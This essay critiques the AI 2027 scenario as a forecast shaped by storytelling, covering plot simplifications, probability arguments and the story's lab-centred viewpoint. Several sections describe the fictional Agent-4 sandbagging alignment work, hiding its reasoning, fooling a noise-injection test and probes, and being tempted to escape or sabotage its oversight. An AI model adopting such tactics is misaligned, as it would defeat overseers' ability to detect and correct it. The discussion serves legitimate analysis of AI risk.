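Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's win-loss record did not differ. Carroll also asked some participants to explain the event they had imagined, but this did not add to the effect, so picturing the event seems to have been enough.

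Imagining an event repeatedly may strengthen the effect. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015) reports a small brain-imaging experiment in which participants rated future events they had imagined often as more plausible, on average, than events they had imagined less often (2.93 versus 2.60).

A more recent experiment found no such effect. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, asked 187 students to list personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. One group then vividly imagined achieving each of nine goals three times, for 15 seconds each time. Their ratings of likelihood did not rise. Anderson and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which imagined events came to seem more likely, so the effect evidently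 depends on what people imagine. It may be weaker for personal goals because people have already thought hard about their chances.

The same could be true of professional AI forecasters, who had dates in mind before they began to write. The *AI 2027* team spent more than half a year on its story, far longer than any of these participants spent imagining, but while Lifland's median for AGI moved towards the story's date, Kokotajlo's moved a year away from it. Two people are too few to settle the question, but if imagining 2027 pulled Kokotajlo's forecast strongly towards that date, his arguments with his colleagues had a larger effect.

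Being easy to imagine can also make a forecast useful. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) distinguishes how probable a future is from how plausible it is, which includes how easily people can imagine it and organise it as a story. According to the paper, a causal sequence "gives thought something to move through", which helps explain why some climate projections lead people to act and others do not. A government that can picture the theft of model weights may guard them better, but the ease of picturing the theft is not evidence that it will happen.

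### Vividness without probabilities

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about language models, compared *AI 2027* to the Linda problem. He sympathised with the aim of getting people to take AI risk seriously, but thought the scenario relied on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. He also complained that it gave no estimates of how likely other scenarios were.

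Marcus gave an example from *AI 2027*, which establishes that Agent-3 exists partly by saying that the President and his advisers have seen an early version in a briefing. He thought this switch from technology to politics hid the lack of an explanation of how anyone built Agent-3. His charge is too broad, since *AI 2027* does describe some of the training methods, although he dismissed those passages as science fiction. But he is right that describing a briefing makes the system feel real without adding evidence that it is feasible.

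He also pointed out that the project published probabilities in a supplement, which he found thoughtful. All the forecasters in it allowed that superhuman coding might not arrive until after 2050, and only one gave it as much as a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. In his view, none of this came through in the thriller. This is a stronger complaint than saying the project gave no probabilities, because the forecasters had stated their uncertainty and most readers of the story would never have seen it.

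Marcus's own calculation is much less convincing. He supposed that the story needs eight critical conditions, treated them as independent, and gave each a probability of 5%, which he called generous. Multiplying gives 0.05^8, or about one chance in 26 billion, and he concluded that the scenario's chance of coming true was indistinguishable from zero. But the result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. If each condition had a probability of 50%, the result would be about 0.4%, and at 80% it would be about 17%.

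Assuming that the stages are independent makes matters worse. If AI systems become superhuman programmers, they are more likely to become superhuman researchers too, so a forecaster has to multiply by the probability of the second event given the first. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, describes ignoring this dependence as a common way to make almost any proposition look improbable. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave him no more than about an even chance at each. But a candidate who has passed four of them is evidently stronger than people thought, so his chances at the last two should rise.

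The probability Marcus gets by multiplying also applies only to one specific ending, in which the AIs keep bioengineered creatures descended from humans in something like offices. People could lose control of AI even if that ending never happened and several of his eight conditions were not met. The multiplication rule is sound, and Marcus may be right that the scenario is very unlikely. But someone who wants a low number can get one by dividing the path into more steps, and a storyteller can add the same steps to make the path more convincing.

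### A story with nothing to hold on to

Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI, objected that the detail in *AI 2027* made it hard to evaluate. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast conversation with Jessica Dai, she said that the smooth narrative gave critical readers nowhere to start. The team had done research, but she found it hard to tell which research supported which claims. She had written earlier that the specific narrative and the display of credentials created "an intended illusion" that the near-term events were basically inevitable. She also asked why forecasters with such wide error bars should focus readers on one line through the middle.

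"Intended" is her inference, and the team's public disclaimers count against it. The question about the line remains regardless of what the team intended. Readers are much more likely to forget an error bar than the only sequence of events they are given.

Dai recalled school debates in which teams built long causal chains from a law to human extinction. Her team had research behind every link, but the conclusion was still plainly untrue. The opposing team would use an equally well-researched chain to argue that the lack of the law would kill everyone. Evidence for each link shows that the link is possible, and a listener who hears ten such links can easily mistake this for evidence that they will all hold.

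Huang and Dai both doubted that the effect works on everyone. Huang thought that people like stories but don't always believe them, especially ones that read like science fiction, and Dai found the novelistic style hard to keep reading. Detail can also provoke disagreement, which was part of its purpose. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander saying that the team wanted something "concrete and detailed enough that people will say no" and then write their own version. Lunt did that because he thought the predictions were way off, and a vague forecast would have given him much less to reject.

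### "One of a branching tree"

When Sun raised the problem of stacked probabilities in their interview, Kokotajlo accepted it. "The more claims you add on, the less likely it gets," he said, and he called the probability of this exact scenario "extremely small". The team claims only that its story is one branch in a tree of possible futures, and its best guess. He expects many broad similarities between the story and what actually happens. He thought most readers had understood this, but gave no evidence beyond his impression.

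The first half of the reply is correct, and it answers any criticism that merely multiplies the steps together. The second half is harder to judge because it depends on how the events are related. If the ten events each have an 80% chance and don't affect one another, all ten happen only 11% of the time, but at least seven happen 88% of the time. A forecaster could then reasonably expect the future to broadly resemble the story while being nearly sure that at least one event won't happen. But suppose each event can happen only if the one before it did, and then has an 80% chance. At least seven events happen only if the first seven all do, and the probability of that is 0.8^7, or 21%.

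*AI 2027* contains both general trends and a plot whose events depend on one another. Computing power could keep growing and scores on coding tests could keep improving even if Chinese spies never steal anything. But in the October crisis, the committee can't vote on Agent-4 unless OpenBrain has built it, someone has found signs of misalignment, and the government has stepped in. It is therefore much safer to expect the future to broadly resemble the trends than the plot.

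Kokotajlo also didn't specify how closely events would have to match the story. Dai suspected that if an event didn't happen on schedule, the team would answer that the general trend was still consistent with the forecast. That suspicion is unfair to people who had published dated milestones and asked others to check them. But without a list of the features that matter, an honest author and a hostile critic can look at the same events in 2028 and disagree about whether the story broadly came true.

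The two endings show readers only one point at which the future could branch. They share everything up to the vote in late 2027, including OpenBrain's lead, the stolen weights, the misaligned Agent-4 and the leaked memo. If the shared part has an 11% chance of happening, the two endings together can't have more than an 11% chance. Readers see no version in which the theft fails, five companies are level, or Agent-4 turns out to be loyal.

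## Which claims about actors and events are altered to make a plot?

When Kokotajlo introduced *AI 2027* online, he wrote that he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality enough to help us all prepare". That suggests a simplification in the story is harmless unless undoing it would change what readers prepare for.

The table applies this test to nine claims. It separates what the authors have admitted from what critics infer, because authors can admit in a footnote that they are uncertain about an event without admitting that the plot required it.

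| Claim in the story | Who says it is a simplification | Does undoing it change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| One American leader, with rivals 3–9 months behind | Authors admit inventing the company; critics dispute the lead | Yes |
| Several Chinese companies become DeepCent | Authors admit it for the name; the later merger is a prediction | Not for the name; yes for the merger |
| Chinese treaty overtures fail | Inferred | Yes |
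| 300,000 AI copies act as one character | Authors admit it and defend it | Yes, if copies can form factions |
| Few model releases | Authors admit it | No |
| The type of government contract | Authors admit it | Hardly |
| Agent-4's particular goals | Authors admit it | Yes |
| AI reasoning becomes unreadable | Authors admit how much depends on it | Yes |
| The AI's scheming is caught and leaked | Authors admit it might go uncaught; the plot motive is inferred | Yes |

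### OpenBrain's missing rivals

The name OpenBrain is harmless, but the company's lead is a forecast. The story focuses on that lead and says little about OpenBrain's American rivals, despite their large share of computing power. In August 2027, *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's AI computing power, China 10%, and all American companies together 70%, so OpenBrain's American rivals hold about half of the world's total, five times as much as China. Yet China has spies, a strategy, and hawks and doves who argue about Taiwan, while these rivals get a few sentences. In July they release models nearly as good as OpenBrain's from January and unsuccessfully ask the government to slow OpenBrain down.

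OpenBrain's competitors are also remarkably cooperative in the slowdown ending, where the President gives most of their computing power to OpenBrain. *AI 2027* concedes in a footnote that such a seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. In a later footnote, they accept token payments, file no lawsuits, and get positions in the enlarged OpenBrain. That could happen, but it is a lot to expect of companies with half the world's AI chips, and readers never see them make the decision.

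In his MIRI commentary, Harms objected to the scenario having a single leading company. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and would stay close, because researchers change employers, talk at parties, publish results and sometimes spy. He expected OpenBrain's competitors to be less than two months behind in January 2027.

If he is right, the October decision about pausing Agent-4 changes. The argument against a pause is that DeepCent is only two months behind. If three American companies were equally close, a pause would also give them the lead, and it would do little for safety unless the government stopped them too. Someone preparing for that future would work on rules that bind every company and care much less about who sits on one company's committee.

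However, AI 2027 does give a reason for the lead, which is that gaps between companies should widen once AI does most of the research. In the scenario's August 2027, OpenBrain's AIs help it make as much algorithmic progress in one month as people alone would make in 25, while DeepCent makes 10 months' worth. A small early advantage could therefore grow quickly, at least if the leader's advances don't leak.

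Replying to Harms in the discussion of the MIRI piece, Kokotajlo said the team's wargames had not lumped the American companies together. He had since come to think the race was closer than he had realised, but still considered a lead of a couple of months a reasonable guess. So the team had treated the rivals as separate players in the wargames, but dropped those roles when it wrote the story. The single leader is partly a forecast and partly a way of keeping the cast small, and it is hard to say how much each reason contributed.

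The story simplifies the American government in a similar way. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. This view is defensible, but it also leaves the White House as the only outside body that can restrain the company, which makes it much easier for one vote to decide the story's outcome.

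### When DeepCent stops being a nickname

AI 2027 names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as companies with strong projects, and says it uses an invented company, DeepCent, to avoid choosing one. This does no harm in the 2025 part of the story, because the plot there doesn't depend on which Chinese company is ahead.

The merger becomes an event in the story in mid-2026, when China's General Secretary starts to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, with a giant data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant. This is a major prediction about Chinese policy, but a reader already used to one Chinese company may hardly notice it.

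Harms was much more comfortable with merging the Chinese companies than the American ones, since he expected Beijing to centralise them, but he doubted *AI 2027*'s account of how this happens. The section is titled "China Wakes Up", and Harms wrote in his MIRI piece that he distrusts stories in which somebody wakes up. He argued that people seldom change their minds suddenly without a big event, and that even after ChatGPT, most people concluded only that AI was probably important. He thought China would be content to follow closely for a while, and doubted that it would sacrifice intelligence operatives to steal Agent-2 by February 2027.

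A gradual awakening is harder to write because it doesn't fit in one chapter. But Harms thought the theft didn't matter much to the overall story, since news of a Chinese nationalisation could provoke the same American reaction. That seems right about the mood in Washington, but the theft also affects the timetable. DeepCent is about six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, after it has started using the stolen model. Without the theft, either something else would have to narrow the gap or the committee would have time for a longer pause.

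China has a natural interest in an arms control treaty in August 2027, but its overtures to American diplomats "lead nowhere". Marcus's complaint that the scenario never considers working with China is too strong, because American officials discuss what a treaty might look like and the slowdown ending includes one. But the only reason given for the early failure is that officials prefer to extend their lead. A successful overture would have removed the main argument for racing two months before the vote. There is no evidence that the overtures were written to fail for that reason, and American officials might well behave this way, but the explanation is very short for such an important event.

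### Three hundred thousand copies, one character

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. The story treats them as a single character that has wishes, makes plans and gets caught.

*AI 2027* defends this in a footnote, arguing that the copies are far more alike than the members of any human organisation and so have fewer factions. No copy minds being shut down, because OpenBrain routinely shuts copies down during research. The collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, for the same reasons that companies and bureaucracies do. Survival helps them achieve their other goals, and those that neglect it tend to lose out to others.

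The argument from similarity is good. Copies have the same weights, so an argument that convinces one copy will probably convince another in the same position. A conspiracy of 300,000 near-identical programs might therefore lack the informers that one of 300,000 people would have within a day.

The comparison with companies is weaker. The footnote applies it to medium-sized groups of copies as well as to the whole collective. If such groups each seek influence and the less ambitious ones lose out, they behave rather like factions. Another footnote says that the collective goes through about a decade of history in two months, during which new ideas spread and mutate. For Agent-5, AI 2027 describes institutions rising and falling and new ideologies forming. An organisation with that much history could easily split. Harms expected something like this in his MIRI commentary, with groups of AIs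 trying to jailbreak one another and coordination taking more and more computing power.

This simplification matters, even though the authors have argued for it, because it affects how OpenBrain can monitor the copies. If the copies always side with each other, OpenBrain has to rely on other systems to watch them, but if they can turn against each other, it could reward them for reporting on each other. The authors were aware of this possibility, since the story's safety research includes playing copies of Agent-3 off against each other.

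AI 2027 describes the Chinese AI in much less detail than Agent-4, its American counterpart. A footnote to the race ending says that the Chinese AI may have somewhat different goals, and that the details were left out because they "didn't seem important".

### Details chosen for brevity or concreteness

Other departures are smaller. For example, *AI 2027* leaves out OpenBrain's incremental releases for brevity, although its authors expect the company to release models more often than every eight months. This makes progress look like a series of jumps from one numbered agent to the next. The omission is harmless because the dates when capabilities arrive stay the same, and the scenario explains that companies keep updating their models between versions.

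OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2, by contrast, is part of the forecast, and the public's shock in October depends on it. Harms expected less secrecy, because companies need to show off their models to attract staff and investors.

*AI 2027* has the Defense Department hire OpenBrain in late 2026 through an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible type of contract that avoids many of the usual procurement rules. Its authors write that they are "not at all confident" this is the most likely arrangement, and that they picked something specific "for the sake of concreteness". A year later in the story, officials amend the same contract to create the Oversight Committee, so a small invented detail becomes the basis for a major event. The choice is harmless because the government could have created a committee under some other agreement, though it would have mattered if the type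 of contract had determined who got a vote.

The choice of Agent-4's goals matters much more, and Lifland gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. In the story, Agent-4 cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects. But the authors also write that an AI like Agent-4 might quite plausibly care to some extent about human well-being, rights or preferences. Slight concern might not stop it from taking control, but it could well stop it from killing everyone, since a superintelligence that is settling space would give up very little by leaving people alive. Whether losing control leads to extinction therefore depends largely on a claim the authors knew was uncertain.

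### Thoughts nobody can read

The change that lets the AIs scheme in private has more technical support. A language model that reasons in text can pass only a little information from one step to the next. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), each token carries log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A model that uses neuralese instead feeds a list of several thousand numbers back into itself, which could carry more than a thousand times as much information.

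*AI 2027* suggests that no leading company was using neuralese in its best models when the forecast was written, probably because the gain was too small to justify the less efficient training. A model trained this way can't process all the words of a sentence at once. *AI 2027* forecasts that this tradeoff will be much better by April 2027. Harms called neuralese a point of major uncertainty because it would need a breakthrough to train efficiently.

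The plot needs something like neuralese, since Agent-4 could hardly scheme against OpenBrain for weeks in plain English that staff could read. The authors offer two substitutes in case neuralese doesn't arrive. Models might think in an efficient artificial language, or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice, so that AIs learn to hide messages in harmless-looking text. The claim that staff can't read the reasoning is less fragile than it looks, because any of the three would make it true. But the authors concede a more optimistic alternative, in which the reasoning stays readable, and give no probability for it. The scenario omits this alternative, which would most change what OpenBrain knows before it has to decide.

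### How Agent-4 gets caught

The story depends on a discovery in September 2027, when Agent-3 tests Agent-4 by adding random noise to some copies. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but these copies get better at some alignment tasks (work on making AIs behave as intended), as if Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing them badly. Agent-4 had foreseen such a test and tried to spoil the comparison by also underperforming on some unrelated tasks, but it guessed wrong about which tasks the testers would use.

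Another sign comes from probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. They often give false alarms, but they show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover while it does unrelated work. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models also show that OpenBrain's methods wouldn't reliably find or remove scheming if it existed. This is enough for the safety researchers to write their memo, though it doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming.

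AI 2027 states that Agent-4's scheming "gets caught", but adds in a footnote that it is "very plausible that such scheming would not be caught". There are three reasons for this doubt: Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at coding and AI research, it is unclear how much effort or expertise the leading company would devote to looking, and an AI might need very little sabotage to make its successor loyal, which would leave less to find.

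This isn't an admission that they added the discovery for the plot. Escaping detection could have a 40% chance and be called very plausible, and detection would still be the better guess. They also describe OpenBrain's level of effort as their best guess. But they haven't said how likely they think detection is, so a reader can't tell whether the story follows the more likely path here.

### Did the story need the discovery?

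The slowdown ending of "AI 2027" depends on the discovery of evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, because without it there is no memo to leak and nothing for the committee to vote on. The race ending could happen without the discovery. In that ending, OpenBrain's quick fixes to Agent-4 fail, and Agent-5 wins people's trust, partly with a fake tool for reading its thoughts. It could have won that trust just as well if nobody had suspected anything.

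The team finished the race ending before writing a more hopeful branch from the same point. This is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that it invented the discovery to create a choice between endings. If the discovery was already in the race version, it had some other purpose. That could have been accuracy, or it could have been drama, since a disaster that people were warned about makes a better tragedy than one nobody saw coming. Outsiders can't tell which without the drafts.

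A forecast that didn't assume the discovery would have to estimate its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 40% chance of catching the scheming. If they do, there is a 50% chance that the evidence reaches people with the power to stop Agent-4, and if it does, a 50% chance that they stop it. The chance of a slowdown is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%.

| What happens | Chance |
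|---|---|
| Nobody catches the scheming | 60% |
| Researchers catch it, but nobody with power acts on the evidence | 20% |
| Decision-makers consider the evidence and continue | 10% |
| Decision-makers consider the evidence and stop | 10% |

In this example, no vote takes place in 80% of cases. The story shows only the last two rows, and because both endings begin with a 6–4 vote, they look about equally likely, which is true only once the discovery and the leak have happened. Someone who prepared for the whole table would put more work into catching the scheming at all, whereas the story would lead them to focus on getting sensible people onto the committee.

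The discovery might also come earlier and matter less. In the MIRI piece, Harms expected that by August 2027 several Agent-3-level systems would have tried to escape, lied to their operators or fallen for staged temptations. He expected almost nobody except alignment researchers to care, and he thought many serious people would dismiss the *New York Times* report as exaggerated. In *AI 2027*, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the report, which, he pointed out, means most people still don't. His version has more evidence of misalignment than *AI 2027* but no turning point, because people don't all find out at once.

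### The AI that waits for the vote

Agent-4's behaviour after the discovery is harder to explain than the discovery. It runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and could presumably read messages about the memo, yet it takes no drastic action while people debate whether to lock it up. One reader asked online why it didn't plant a back door in the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leak damaging information about the staff who wanted to stop it.

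One author called this the best objection the team had received so far. The author had already considered the problem and left the story unchanged because there were several possible explanations. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics. The committee might make its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. An early escape would be very risky. The race ending already showed Agent-4 talking its way out of trouble, so perhaps the objection only made the slowdown ending less likely. In the team's wargames, no player running the AI had tried the reader's strategies.

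This is the closest any author has come to admitting that an event was kept for the story's sake, though it falls well short of an admission. The author thought the event was defensible. The objection still has force, because the slowdown ending requires Agent-4, a superhuman hacker, to stay passive for exactly as long as the committee needs. The wargames are weak support because the people playing Agent-4 lacked its hacking ability.

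*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, also questions the timetable. Its author thinks Agent-4 might be reluctant to build its own replacement and might deliberately work slowly. The critique gives a 58.2% chance of a delay of three months or more if Agent-4 doubted that it could make Agent-5 loyal enough. That figure is implausibly precise, but such a delay would matter to the plot because DeepCent is two months behind and could take the lead. In the story, making Agent-5 loyal is difficult but Agent-4 is "up to the challenge", and OpenBrain keeps its lead.

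### Why plots wait for someone important

In *The Protagonist Problem* (Uncanny Magazine, 2021), the novelist and historian Ada Palmer and the novelist Jo Walton describe a pattern, protagonismos, that fits the October crisis well. Walton coined the word for the quality of being the kind of person stories happen to. They extend it to characters the plot waits for, as when armies don't march and superweapons don't fire until the hero arrives. They don't object to individual stories of this kind, but they worry that when nearly every story works this way, people come to believe that the real world does too.

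History books also tend to credit large changes to a few famous people. Most of these changes come from many people and causes acting together, but an author with three pages for three centuries has room for only a few names. Someone who has to cover the world's AI industry in a story people can read in an hour has much the same problem, and focusing on one company and its committee, as AI 2027 does with OpenBrain, is a natural solution.

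Their alternative is what they call a tapestry book, a type of bestseller they think was common until the late 1980s. In Arthur Hailey's *Hotel* (1965), a desk clerk chooses a room for a couple, and that choice later affects who survives a disaster. The clerk doesn't have to appear again. *AI 2027* has a few characters like this. The insider whose login helps the Chinese thieves and the whistleblower who leaks the memo both change the course of events and then disappear from the story, but for most of October the future depends on a committee.

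Palmer and Walton's evidence is their own wide reading. They didn't count plots or test whether readers' beliefs changed, and they suggest that the protagonist problem may be only a small cause of recent crises.

In *Biases Of Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson gave a broader list of differences between fiction and life, based on a writing teacher's list of common mistakes. Fictional people have simpler and clearer motives, fight harder for what they want, and come into open conflict more often. Their plans determine what happens, and chance and large social forces matter less than they do in life. The teacher warned that accidents mustn't decide the outcome, and that a helpful coincidence is "deadly" because readers won't believe it.

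By that standard, *AI 2027* looks a lot like fiction. China plans the theft, OpenBrain chooses secrecy, Agent-4 sabotages research, and a whistleblower decides to go to the press. No one loses a crucial month to a fire or a bankruptcy. Agent-4 is unlucky once, when it guesses wrong about the test, which is mentioned in a footnote.

Hanson's list is only a reason to look more closely at such claims, because it records what one teacher thought made fiction work and doesn't measure real events. Hanson added that stories tend to reward good behaviour, but the race ending doesn't reward it. Also, if machines become much better at planning than people are, plans may come to determine more of what happens, as in fiction.

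### Do audiences reward turning points?

Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024), in *Narrative reversals and story success*, analysed 3,713 films, 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels and 1,133 fundraising pitches. They scored words from very negative to very positive, averaged the scores over a window that moved through each text, and used an algorithm to find reversals, the points where the trend changed from rising to falling or from falling to rising.

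Stories with more and larger reversals did better. Among films, going from the fewest reversals to the most predicted a rise of about 1.4 stars on IMDb's ten-star scale. The relationship also held among episodes of the same television series and among fundraising pitches, which were the closest thing in the study to a forecast written to persuade. For the pitches, going from the fewest reversals to the most predicted a rise of 39 percentage points in the chance of reaching the target.

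Those comparisons are between extremes. On their own, the number and size of reversals explained about 2% of the variation in film ratings and 0.3% in episode ratings. Knight and colleagues also point out that their studies can't show that reversals cause success. A change in the tone of the words is also a crude measure of a turning point, since a committee could make a fateful decision in neutral language.

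The findings suggest that turning points could become too common in well-known forecasts even if no forecaster distorts anything. Suppose a hundred people each write an honest best guess, and ten of them happen to expect a theft, a leak and a close vote. If readers prefer those ten forecasts, they will be the ones that become well known, and turning points will be more common in them than in the full hundred. Nobody has tested this on forecasts, and the tendency would be slight if the effects were as small as those in the study.

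### Conflict without a storyteller

A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that competition and secrecy also cause conflict outside of stories. Companies race because being first is valuable, and governments steal secrets they can use. Leaving thefts and leaks out of a forecast might therefore distort it.

*AI 2027* gives ordinary commercial reasons for the secrecy. Companies often have results for months before they release a model, partly because they test it for safety, and OpenBrain sees large gains from continuing to train Agent-2 instead of selling it. Secrecy then makes a leak more likely. In the scenario's January 2027, 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 from the government know what Agent-2 can do. If 250 people knew about a dangerous AI and each independently had a 1% chance of going to the press, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. With a 0.1% chance each,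 it would be 22%. A leak is therefore plausible even if the plot doesn't need one, although fewer people would have seen the memo and their decisions wouldn't be independent.

The best support for this reply comes from Harms, because he doubted so many of the story's devices and still expected more conflict than it shows. The devices he doubted in the MIRI piece were the clear leader, the stolen weights, China's awakening and the secrecy. He expected fiercer competition, a more formidable China, and quite possibly a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027. He was under some of the same pressures, since he was about to publish a novel exploring a Chinese nationalisation of AI, but he had no reason to protect this plot.

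The reply is convincing about rivalry in general but much less so about the sequence of events. Competition makes a theft, a leak and a rushed decision more likely at some company at some time, but it gives little reason to expect all three at the same company within eight months, each in time to set up the next.

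## Why is the story usually told from inside a leading AI lab?

The theft, the leak and the vote in *AI 2027* all concern one company, and the story shows most of the surrounding events from inside that company or the White House. Most people will encounter advanced AI elsewhere, such as at work or in the news, so this viewpoint needs explaining.

The French literary theorist Gérard Genette distinguished between who tells a story and whose eyes the reader sees it through. He called the latter "focalization" and described three forms. The narrator can know more than any character, know only what one character knows, or report only what a bystander would notice, without access to anyone's thoughts.

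*AI 2027* tells readers what some actors are thinking and describes others only from the outside. Readers learn for certain that Agent-4 is misaligned, while OpenBrain's staff have only circumstantial evidence. Readers also learn that the President is used to flatterers who later betray him, that China's General Secretary had long dreamed of an economy built on manufacturing, and that OpenBrain's researchers know these are the last months in which their work matters. The American public appears mostly as percentages. In July 2027, 25% of people approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend. The scenario doesn't follow the thinking of any individual voter, worker or senator.

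### Counting the settings

The story has 15 dated sections before it splits into two endings. Each section counts toward the setting that takes up the most paragraphs, excluding folding boxes, charts and footnotes.

| Main setting | 2025–2026 | January–October 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| US government | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Markets and the public | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| China's government and DeepCent | 1 | 0 | 1 |

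A few sections mix settings, especially those for February, August and October 2027, and another reader might assign one or two of them differently. OpenBrain is the main setting for just under half of the sections, which is less than the story's reputation might suggest. The focus narrows over time. Two of the first five sections take place mainly among customers, workers and investors, but from January 2027, as AI becomes powerful enough to have its largest effects on the wider world, nine out of ten take place inside OpenBrain or the US government.

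AI 2027 never gives several important actors a section of their own. Congress issues subpoenas in October 2027 and later passes some payments for displaced workers. In the slowdown ending, the courts come up only because the Oversight Committee expects them to object if the committee decides who wins the 2028 election. Britain's AI testing institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as release outside the company, so the British government learns nothing. Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips, and both superpowers move forces around the island, yet Taiwan's government never does anything.

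### How a viewpoint becomes a claim

A story told through to its ending implicitly accounts for everything that affected that ending, so if an actor never does anything, the story implies that the actor made no difference. Leaving an actor out of just one chapter isn't a forecast about that actor.

In AI 2027, for example, the October subpoenas go to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. If researchers testified in public that their company's AI might be plotting against it, they could change or delay the committee's vote. But the story goes straight to the vote and doesn't return to the subpoenas. It may skip the hearings because they would come too late, which is reasonable when AI is making a year's progress every week, but readers have to work this out themselves.

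Protests also have very different effects depending on who is protesting. In late 2026, 10,000 people march against AI in Washington and nothing visible follows. In October 2027, the White House wants to replace OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down after "intense employee protests". Yet by June of that year, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to its research, so it is hard to see why their objections would worry the White House more than voters' would. The story is told from inside the lab, and it gives the lab's employees an influence that its own account of automation doesn't explain.

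In the story, public opinion can affect the future only by influencing the ten people on the committee. They vote to slow down in one ending partly because of public pressure, but the same pressure comes before the opposite vote in the race ending.

Leaving out several unlikely interventions can add up to a large error. Suppose Congress, the courts, rival companies, allies and voters each have a 10% chance of delaying OpenBrain by several months. A storyteller following the most likely path would leave out all five. If they act independently, the chance that at least one causes a delay is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The real figure would probably be lower, since the actions of voters and Congress tend to be correlated, but it could still be much higher than the zero implied by the story.

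Work gets even less attention than politics. According to a side note in the document version of the scenario, by October 2027 AI does 25% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, while unemployment has risen by only 1% in a year. If a fifth of American jobs were remote in 2024, AI would have taken 5% of all jobs in about three years. For unemployment to stay within its normal range, most of the people affected would have to find other work or stop looking for it. *AI 2027* mentions that AI has created new jobs and that economists disagree about its effects, but it doesn't show what happened to the displaced workers.

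AI 2027's two endings describe displaced workers in 2028 in almost the same words. In both, AIs in government manage the transition "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced", and politicians are unusually generous to those who lose out. This similarity may be defensible because the AI in the race ending is pretending to be loyal, so the two worlds should look alike to ordinary people. Still, it is strange to predict that millions of people will be content without following any of them in the story. Many would presumably be angry about losing a career even if they were well compensated.

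### Why the lab?

The forecast assumes that AI systems speed up AI research and that companies keep their best systems to themselves. If so, the most important events happen inside a company months before outsiders hear of them, which is the best reason to tell the story from there. Similarly, a history of the atomic bomb has to cover Los Alamos in 1944 in more detail than Congress, and few readers would call that a bias.

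Telling the story from inside a lab is then only as justified as the claim that AI will speed up AI research. The reviewer in Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* agreed that AI would automate much of its own research, but thought it would take longer because labs are much shorter of chips for experiments than of people to write code. The review compares two labs, each with 1,000 human researchers. One has 5 million top-end chips for experiments and 200,000 automated coders, and the other has 6 million chips and about 33,000 coders. The reviewer would bet on the second, and expected superhuman coders to speed up research by between 20% and a factor of three, whereas *AI 2027* has them speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of four.

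This disagreement about chips also affects where the story should take place, because labs pay for chips with money from customers and investors. According to the Inference review, the scenario has labs using 80–87% of their computing power for research and development in 2027, and the leading lab reaching $120 billion in revenue by the second quarter, while OpenAI itself expected $125 billion in 2029. If revenue came in more slowly, research would slow down too. Companies deciding whether to buy AI and investors deciding whether to keep funding it would then help set the pace, and a story about AI progress would need to follow them.

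Familiarity with the labs is another likely cause. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed it. Of the five authors introduced on the site, only Kokotajlo has a leading AI company in his biography, but he led the team. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Sun asked him who he would especially like to see writing scenarios, particularly where the team had gaps in its knowledge. He said mostly people at AI companies, many of whom expect something like *AI 2027* and are too busy building it to write about it. He particularly wanted to hear from optimists, who would disagree with the team about how things would turn out but would see events from a similar position.

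Kokotajlo also recalled a workshop at AI Impacts, a small forecasting organisation, where people had to write short stories about the future. Some, like him, wrote a series of dated events. Others followed a character through an ordinary day, such as a woman in 2035 talking to her AI husband, and he thought of these as closer to a fiction contest. That fairly describes the stories he remembered, but it may have suggested that forecasts are about labs and that ordinary life belongs in fiction. A forecaster could also write a series of dated events about an accountant's life.

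Information about labs is also scarce, which makes an insider's account more valuable to readers. Sun told Kokotajlo that journalists like her depend on what people in the field choose to publish, and that the views of journalists and policymakers are skewed towards those willing to write a blog post or pick up the phone. This explains why a story set in a lab finds an audience, but it isn't evidence that the story is accurate. The scenes that offer readers something new are also the ones they are least able to judge. Hardly anyone can check a forecast of what a safety team will tell its chief executive, whereas anyone can compare a forecast of unemployment with the monthly figures.

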